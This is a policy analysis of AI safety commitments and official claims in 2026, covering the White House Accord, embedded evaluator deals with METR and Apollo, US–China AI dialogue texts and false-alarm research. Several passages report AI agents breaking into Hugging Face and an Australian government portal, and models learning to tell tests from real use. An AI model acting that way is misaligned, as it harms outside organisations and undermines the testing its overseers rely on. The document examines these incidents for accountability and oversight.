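Trump described the accord fairly accurately. He called it "morally binding", which is roughly what a political commitment is, and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect", a modest claim for a president to make about an agreement he had just signed. A listener who heard both phrases would not have expected inspectors or fines. But he went too far when he added that "we're going to have it be nice and safe", because nothing the companies had signed that day could support that prediction about the danger.

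Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that the companies had agreed to multiple layers of auditing and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. But an audit should give people confidence only if it could have found problems, and the accord doesn't guarantee that the public would hear about any it found.

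### The case that it is still useful

The best argument for the accord is that six competitors publicly endorsed outside audits. The National Law Review compares the accord's four layers to risk management at banks and listed companies, where managers are not the only judges of whether their controls work. Rules of this kind might also last longer than detailed technical requirements, which AI research could soon make obsolete. Legislators could later turn the accord into law by defining who counts as independent and what auditors must report. Crowell & Moring says a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, already contains many of the same principles.

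A voluntary standard can also gain some legal force without a new law. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) observes that commitments like these can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. For example, if an AI system caused damage and its developer had never hired an outside auditor, the injured party could point out that six leading companies had publicly said every developer should have one.

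The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also enforce these promises, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise can count as deception. But it would struggle to prove that a company had lied about what it "believes". A specific statement, such as "an outside auditor has examined this model", would be easier to test. The agency would also have to show that the false promise mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker is audited. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the government's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy and consults the same companies.

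The accord's one firm commitment, worded with "will," carries a legal risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

### Where the signatories stood in December

Two months later, the accord gained some deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the six companies (xAI now appears under the name SpaceX), and the White House published what they had agreed. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports these dates:

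| Step | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The signatories "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" |

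These deadlines improve on the accord because outsiders can check whether companies meet them, for example by seeing whether a company has an external auditor on December 31. In the earlier calculation about audience costs, this makes the public more likely to notice a broken promise but does not increase the penalty.

Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. They could also delay the board review without breaking a promise, because they only "aim" to hold it. The only published account of the meeting is a White House readout, not a text that the companies signed.

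### The promise of employee-like access

In September, before the accord, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more demanding promise. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

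More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders quickly set out what would make such evaluations credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, says that evaluators should control what they write, be open about their methods and access, and have no other significant business with the company they are assessing.

On the same day, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. The choice did not meet that last condition. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report their findings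 or who should fund them.

Negotiations over publication departed further from the promise. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

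On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the terms.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, published its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) give further details.

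| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access to systems | Broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free discussion only with employees OpenAI has approved |
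| Publishing | No prior approval, but Anthropic can redact a few kinds of information | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what employees say | Not described | Only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Explaining redactions | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the September promise, but it covers only METR, and Anthropic has two lower tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest and needs the company's permission to publish, which is hard to reconcile with "without editorial control". The comparison with OpenAI may also favor Anthropic somewhat, because outsiders know about METR's access largely from Anthropic's own announcement, whereas Apollo itself described the limits on its work at OpenAI, which critics then examined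 in detail.

OpenAI's arrangement is useful but falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

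Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI plausibly met its commitment under the White House Accord but did not meet Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the four assessors. Whether a critic sees the four contracts as a kept or broken promise therefore depends on which promise the critic remembers. The announcement would probably have looked like good news if Altman had promised in September only what OpenAI delivered in November.

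Altman's strong pledge may have got more out of OpenAI than a modest one would have. Public promises gave evaluators and journalists something to hold the companies to in October, when both companies were reportedly asking for editorial control, and Anthropic then gave up most of that control over METR. But Anthropic had publicly promised to allow independent publication before it asked for control, so the promise did not stop it from asking. Pressure from evaluators and the prospect of press coverage may have mattered as much as the promise.

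### Who became disillusioned

OpenAI's pledge fits the disillusionment hypothesis better than most of the arms-control cases do, at least among specialists. Altman made a strong claim, evaluators and safety researchers took it seriously, the company delivered something weaker, and people blamed the claim. The clearest example comes from Tomek Korbak, who called Altman's words "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak was one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired. He had been its technical contact for two outside groups that investigated how the company's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

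A company controls its own access rules, so a careful company would almost always deliver the access it promised. In the earlier model of lost credibility, trust falls furthest when a company breaks such a promise. Korbak may have other reasons to criticise a company that fired him, but Von Arx made much the same complaint.

However, the last step of the hypothesis did not happen, because neither Korbak nor Von Arx turned against embedded evaluation. Korbak said that it would work only if auditors really got employee-level access, and Von Arx wanted assessors to be able to interview more staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned on 30 September that the idea "may not amount to much" if companies withheld access or ignored the findings, but Apollo still signed up for the pilot. Like the governments disappointed with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these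 specialists responded to a weak result by asking for a stronger agreement.

It is harder to tell whether broken promises have made the public distrust AI companies. Americans distrusted them well before the promises of 2026, so that distrust can't have begun as a reaction to Altman's pledge or the White House Accord. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, about six in ten US adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. The survey answers also don't show whether people were thinking of broken promises, since someone who had never heard of the 2023 commitments could have given the same ones.

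Incidents are a more obvious cause of any later fall in trust. The break-in at Hugging Face was dramatic and easier to understand than the dispute over embedded evaluators, which concerns approved lists and redactions. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, which would be a reason to distrust it whatever it had promised.

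Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is a rough way to separate the two explanations. Both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both promised employee-like access in September, but Anthropic has so far come closer to providing it. If broken pledges matter to the public, trust in OpenAI should have fallen further than trust in Anthropic after 16 November, and mostly among people who had heard about the pledge. To test this, pollsters would have to ask about each company by name and check what respondents knew. They would also need to ask people why they had changed their minds, because the California lawsuit came in the same week as OpenAI's announcement.

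## Government statements on AI agreements and AI risk

A government that announces an AI agreement is also speaking about what other governments will do, unlike a company making a safety pledge. The first big announcement of this kind came in November 2023, when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park.

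In the declaration, the governments recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It was unusual for the United States and China to sign a joint statement about this. The governments' commitments were much weaker and did not require them to restrain any AI developer. They resolved to study the risks together, support an international network of safety research and keep meeting, and they accepted that their policies might differ.

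The British government headlined its announcement "Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI", although the countries had agreed only that AI *should* be safe and responsible. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak went much further in his closing speech, saying he believed the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He was predicting how far the danger would fall, one day after the declaration came out and before anyone had done any of the work.

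The governments did most of what the text required. They met again in Seoul in May 2024, and a panel of scientists published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025. But at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a closing statement that about 60 countries, including China, supported. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

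This looks like a retreat from Bletchley, but Sunak's speech does little to explain it. Voters had replaced both governments by then, and Vance's position did not come from disappointment with the declaration. The people who were disappointed wanted governments to do more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and asked governments to take AI's security risks more seriously.

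### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later.

The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government could let AI software analyse radar data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. If that person had six minutes to decide and no other source of information, they would have little real control. The statement did not define control or offer any way to check it, and neither government will show the other how its nuclear command system works.

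American officials presented the statement as a first for the two countries, which was accurate and did not imply that nuclear war had become less likely. The statement required little new of the United States, which had already declared in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. Biden left office two months later. His administration had held only one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

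Little came of the statement, but there was no visible backlash. Nobody had promised much, few voters had heard of the statement, and outsiders could not have detected a breach. Any of these could explain the lack of backlash, so we can't infer from this case whether modest wording protects an agreement from disillusionment.

### The September 2026 texts, line by line

Donald Trump, president again by 2026, met Xi three times between May and November that year. Expectations grew before there were many results to judge. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes "months of expectations" before the May summit, and the specialists it consulted were already discussing the "uncertain promise" of the new dialogue channels.

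The US and Chinese governments each published an account of the results of the September summit in Washington. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday night, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of eight points.

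| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
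| Incident channel | The countries "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | The countries "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

The American wording means that the governments had already set up the dialogue, while the Chinese wording means that they had agreed to set it up. The difference may not matter, because officials had started talking. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported AI talks between the two teams on 21 September, which would explain why both texts refer to the "next" exchange.

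The November date is hard to use as a test. According to The Korea Times, the American text appeared to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, both governments kept the promise by attending a summit they had already planned. If the text meant a session of the new dialogue, outsiders would need a record showing that officials held one and what they discussed.

Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the disputed term "super intelligence", according to Mint. Beijing's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance to the US side's position". NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* paraphrased this as Beijing having "valued" the American term, which made a polite refusal to argue sound like approval.

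Chinese officials also claimed more than their own list contained. Xi told Trump that the two sides "can" continue their dialogue and together guard against the misuse of AI, in remarks quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Two days later, his foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had *agreed* to this, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). None of the eight points contains such an agreement. Wang also predicted that the visit would have "a far-reaching impact on world peace and development", which nobody could support the day after a summit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw some value in the new working groups.

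### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the most practical item in the two texts and the least developed. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* said the governments were still expected to settle the details in the following days.

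An "AI incident" could mean an AI agent escaping from a company's test and breaking into a foreign government's website, a criminal gang using a chatbot to attack a hospital, or a military drone firing at the wrong ship. A government that counted only the drone case could stay silent about the other two and still say it had kept the agreement. Something close to the first example had happened that summer, when OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal. The two texts leave open whether Washington would have to warn Beijing if something similar happened to a Chinese ministry.

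Berkowitz notes that some people compared the channel with the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is too generous to the new channel. The American and Soviet governments created their hotline, which was a teleprinter link and not a telephone, with a memorandum of June 1963. The memorandum specified the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and the machines each side would supply. The line was working by the end of August.

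A 1971 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents might be a better model. Each side undertook to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. That wording leaves room for argument, but an official who learned of an accident could use it to decide whether to notify the other side. The September texts contain no such guidance about AI.

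A channel also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. In its account of the September summit, Xinhua also reported that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they were still working on the problem more than three years after the declined call.

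### From no illusions to a major achievement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a careful preview of the Shenzhen meeting on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". These were modest expectations that people could check, at least if the governments published what they exchanged.

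Trump had been less encouraging in September, when he told reporters that America was leading and said, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News). Countries can compare testing methods without sharing their technology, so he and Bessent did not quite contradict each other. But a Chinese negotiator would have had reason to wonder how much Bessent could deliver.

On 20 November, the day after the leaders met, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions. He described the agreement in three ways during the interview, as reported by The Straits Times and Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Agreements matching these descriptions would have very different effects.

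| Bessent's wording | A ship's defences fire automatically at an incoming missile | An officer approves a large attack, then drones choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | Not allowed, unless a person confirms the shot | Not allowed, unless a person confirms each target |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed, unless one shot counts as major | Probably not allowed |
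| "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed |

The first version would require both countries to change how they use weapons they already have, because some ship defences can fire without waiting for a person. The third would require almost no change, since any general who orders an attack counts as a human involved in launching it. A viewer who heard the first version and later learned that the leaders meant the third could reasonably feel misled.

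Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would then be involved only to carry out the recommendation.

No written statement recorded the agreement, but Bessent at one point spoke of what "it says", as if quoting a document. This may just have been loose phrasing. The White House's Rapid Response 47 account on X posted his first and broadest version of the claim. Frudd reports that The Epoch Times asked the White House for more about the agreement and got no reply before publication. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, although his headline, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, stated the agreement as fact.

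The Chinese account mentioned only human control of AI in general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries "should" ensure this, and does not record Trump's answer. Xi had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, according to Khaleej Times, so it's hard to tell from the Chinese account whether anything new happened in Shenzhen.

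The 2026 claim therefore covers far more military decisions than the 2024 one but rests on much weaker evidence.

| | Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Any" military decisions, or only "major" ones |
| American source | The White House's written account | A television interview |
| Chinese source | A written account that includes the same point | A general remark by Xi about human control |
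| Means of checking | None | None |

If Trump and Xi did reach an understanding, their officials could put it in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the leaders are due to meet again. If both governments then publish the same account of it, Bessent will have been premature rather than wrong. When he spoke, however, the Pentagon was moving to use autonomous weapons more. Frudd notes that in September the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities.

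### One president, several positions

Trump's own statements make it hard to know what Americans should have expected.

| When | What Trump said about AI and China |
|---|---|
| Before the September summit | He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and this was "China's position also" |
| 26 September | The United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" |
| At the Shenzhen summit | The United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" |
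| 20 November | He and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" |
| After the summit, to Fox News | Both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" |

These statements are just about compatible, since a president might oppose a global regulator and still accept a few rules that he and Xi had chosen themselves. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the refusal, and a reader who saw that headline on 19 November would have been surprised to hear of joint guardrails the next day. The only guardrails in any published text are the dialogue and the unfinished channel.

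Contradictory claims may raise expectations less than one clear exaggeration does. Supporters of AI regulation can remember what the speaker said about guardrails, while opponents can remember what he said about brakes. Both groups might later feel betrayed, or neither might have believed him.

### Reassurance and warnings about the danger

Officials also make claims about the danger itself, which they can overstate or understate. In a speech in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak warned that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely, then said it was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now". These statements are consistent because he was warning about an unlikely future, not an immediate danger.

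Trump has tended to be reassuring about AI. At the Shenzhen summit he called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that required care, and he had earlier dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help America.

The phrase "almost completely good" is not a statement about risk. Someone could fairly use it to describe a technology with a 99 per cent chance of making everyone richer and a 1 per cent chance of killing millions, even though that technology would be one of the most dangerous things anyone had built. To reassure people honestly, an official would have to explain why the worst outcomes are unlikely.

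Bessent made a more specific mistake in his CNBC interview when he said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few months earlier. He exaggerated the danger from China and left out a danger at home. His claim was also convenient, because it presented a safety problem as a reason for American laboratories to move faster.

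More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a permanent loss of human control, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They also warned that models could increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities.

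The break-in at Hugging Face came five months later. It did not prove the panel wrong, because the panel had meant a situation with no clear way to regain control, and people discovered and investigated this attack. But a reader who remembered only that current systems "lacked the capabilities" would have been badly surprised. The panel's statement covered only the systems of its time, and such statements date quickly when new models appear every few months.

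Individual scientists and AI insiders have been blunter. How easily events can discredit a warning depends on whether it includes a date and a probability.

| Warning | Date or probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence is coming, and the human era will end soon afterwards | Within 30 years | Nothing of the kind by 2023 |
| Hundreds of scientists and executives, May 2023: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None | Hardly anything |
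| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024: AI may cause human extinction | 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years | Very little before 2054, and not much then |
| Alexandr Wang of Meta, November 2026: it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a vastly superior AI | None | Someone building such an AI and keeping control of it |

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, also gave a range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His single figure of 30 years ran out in 2023, but the range extends to 2030. In the vaccine experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues, fewer people felt let down when they were given a range than when they were given a single number.

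An accurate warning about an unlikely disaster will usually look like a false alarm. If the true chance of extinction is 15 per cent, in line with Hinton's estimate, there is an 85 per cent chance that it will not happen, and many people will then say that he raised a false alarm.

A short calculation shows how little one should conclude from a quiet decade. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Hinton is right, at 15 per cent over 30 years, and that there is no risk at all. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of surviving the first ten years on Hinton's view is the cube root of 0.85, or about 0.95. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that Hinton is right falls only from 50 to

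0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49 per cent.

If he had instead predicted a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years, it would fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9 per cent. Scientists who give near-certain warnings with short deadlines therefore risk much more of their credibility, and perhaps some of their colleagues' too.

### Whether false alarms reduce the response to later warnings

Psychologists and weather researchers have studied this question for decades. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory experiments in which he warned people of a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. They showed less fear when he repeated the warning. This supports the idea that false alarms weaken later warnings, but participants could only wait for the shock, so the experiments measured fear rather than precautions.

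For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996, Bertha and Fran, had threatened the state and then struck North Carolina. The false alarm over Bertha had little influence on whether people left home for Fran. Residents seemed to make up their own minds about each storm rather than keep track of how often the authorities had been right.

Evidence on tornadoes suggests the opposite. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms, but the proportion varies by place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. The study controlled for many other differences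 between places, though a study of this kind can't rule out all of them.

This is probably the most worrying result for people who issue AI warnings, because it measures deaths rather than opinions. The effect also seems moderate, since most people in areas with high false-alarm rates evidently still responded to enough warnings to stay alive, even though the warnings were usually wrong.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested a possible remedy in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, with advice that sometimes proved unnecessary. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast made people follow the advice more and decide better. This suggests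 that people warning about AI would do better to state the odds than to wait until a disaster is nearly certain.

Weather research may not carry over well to AI. A tornado warning expires within an hour, and everyone can see whether the tornado came, while Hinton's warning covers 30 years. People also know how to shelter from a tornado, but a voter who hears that AI might end humanity has no similar way to take protection. And tornado warnings come from a single weather service, whereas warnings about AI come from hundreds of scientists, executives and campaigners who disagree with one another. If one of them predicts a disaster by a certain date and it doesn't happen, the public may blame all of them or forget who made the prediction.

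A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent enormous sums repairing software that could not handle the new date. Very little failed on 1 January, and many people concluded that the experts had made up the problem. If governments imposed strict controls on AI and no disaster followed, critics could draw the same conclusion.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss if they saw it as proof that they were safe, and more if they saw how close the disaster had come. Officials can encourage either view of an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face. They could say that the safeguards worked in the end, or that it took an attack on another company to expose the problem. Both might be true, but the first would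 make listeners less willing to pay for better safeguards.

### Claims already ahead of their texts

Several official claims have already gone beyond anything the governments published.

| Claim | Published support when the official spoke | What could disappoint people who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, 2023: Bletchley will tip the balance in humanity's favour | Promises to study the risks and meet again | A serious AI accident, or governments losing interest |
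| White House, September 2026: the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" | A Chinese text that uses "AI" throughout | Very little, since nobody's safety depends on the name |
| Wang, September 2026: the leaders agreed to prevent the misuse of AI jointly | A dialogue and a planned channel | A cyberattack by one country on the other using AI |
| Bessent, November 2026: humans will be involved in any military AI decision | None | Either military using a weapon that chooses its own targets |
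| Trump, November 2026: he and Xi agreed on joint guardrails | A dialogue and a planned channel | No new rules by the time he leaves office |

Wang, Bessent and Trump had first-hand knowledge of the talks, so their accounts may be accurate. The Biden–Xi statement doesn't belong in the table because American officials claimed roughly what both governments had written down.

Only Sunak's claim is old enough to have disappointed many people, and there is little sign that it did. The specialists who complained about the Paris summit wanted governments to do more of what they had begun at Bletchley. The 2026 claims are a few weeks to a few months old, and governments still have time to do what they promised. If support for AI agreements fell this winter, it would be too early to blame broken promises.

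The incident channel will probably be the first real test, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems and could do so across the Pacific. If the country responsible uses the channel promptly, the September texts will look better than their wording deserved. If it stays silent, each government can still claim that the event was not an "incident", and voters who expected a crisis hotline will learn that the governments never agreed when to use it.

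## How to word an announcement

In November nobody could know whether China would keep a promise about military AI, but American officials could easily have checked whether both governments had a written version of it. To avoid that kind of mistake, officials need a procedure that starts before the signing and ends with a public progress report. Experiments support part of this procedure, and the rest is based on past mistakes and the judgement of people who have negotiated or checked agreements.

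### Agree on the wording before signing

Negotiators should settle the public description of an agreement as well as its text. Ideally, both governments publish the same few sentences at the same time. After the Shenzhen summit, China had released its readout but Washington had not yet done so, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

If the two sides can't agree on a description, they can list their differences. In September, one sentence would have been enough: "The United States calls this technology super intelligence, China calls it AI, and both mean the same thing here."

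Definitions matter more than names. Paula DeSutter, who ran the US State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, gives an example in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). The INF Treaty prohibited the Soviet Union from possessing SS-23 missiles after 1988. In 1990 the United States discovered that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had SS-23s. None had joined the treaty, so whether Moscow had broken it depended on who "possessed" the missiles. The United States accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith, but the accusation did not settle who possessed them.

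Cases like this are good evidence that undefined words cause disputes, but nobody has tested whether a shared description makes public disillusionment less likely.

### Check the draft sentence by sentence

The official drafting the announcement should mark each sentence with its level of claim, then narrow or delete any sentence that claims more than the agreement's text supports. The example below shows how this might work for the invented agreement between Norland and Sudria on AI accidents.

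| Draft sentence | Level of claim | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| "We will warn each other within 48 hours if a laboratory loses control of an AI system." | What the parties signed | Keep |
| "Inspectors will see everything that happens in Sudria's data centres." | What they will carry out | "Inspectors can visit four named data centres twice a year." |
| "Our families are now safe from runaway AI." | How far the danger has fallen | Delete |
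| "Two old rivals have become partners." | What the agreement says about relations | Delete |

Changing "are now safe" to "may now be safer" would not be enough, because small hedges made little difference to readers in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. The official should instead say what the agreement does not cover, who checks it, what the checks cannot detect and when the next report will appear. Norland's government might say:

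> The inspections cover only these four data centres. Our own inspectors will visit them, but they could miss a model that someone trains between visits. We will publish our first report on 1 March.

DeSutter makes the same point about visits in *The Foreign Service Journal*, calling an on-site inspection "essentially just a snapshot". There is also a precedent for fixing a date for the report, since US law requires the president to report to Congress on arms-control compliance by 15 April each year, according to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*.

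The evidence is strongest for stating the limits. In the vaccine experiment, people who had seen a range were less likely to feel let down by bad news. But admitting drawbacks can also reduce acceptance somewhat, and no one has run the same experiment on an arms agreement. The evidence is weaker for deleting claims about danger and friendship. Malhotra and Margalit found that optimism sometimes helps a leader, so the main reason to delete these claims is that nobody can support them.

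### What verification allows an official to say

An official can only report compliance that somebody can check. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the SALT agreements counted launchers because nobody could count warheads without on-site inspections, which Moscow refused. A president could therefore give good evidence about the number of Soviet launchers, but not about the number of warheads they carried.

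The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, adjusts its claims to how much access it has. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and a protocol giving inspectors extra information and access. The IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material" had remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could say this only about the material they had declared. John Kerry should have included the word "declared" when he spoke about Syria's chemical weapons in 2014, as Barack Obama did.

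*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) says that writers on AI who borrow from nuclear history often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA looks inside a country for nuclear material that someone has diverted from civilian use. In arms control, each government checks whether the other's observed behaviour fits the limits they agreed. An AI agreement could use either method, but they support different claims. With the IAEA's method, an official could say that inspectors had found no sign of a company using its declared computers for banned training. With the arms-control method, she could say that the conduct her government had observed in the other country was consistent with the agreement. Neither method would let her say that nobody was building a dangerous AI.

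*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on certain chips. A large run is fairly easy to notice because it needs many chips and a lot of power, but a country could hide a cluster of computers or split a run between several firms. Better algorithms could also let a permitted run produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. If training became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a run just under the limit could achieve what would have taken eight times as much computation when the governments signed.

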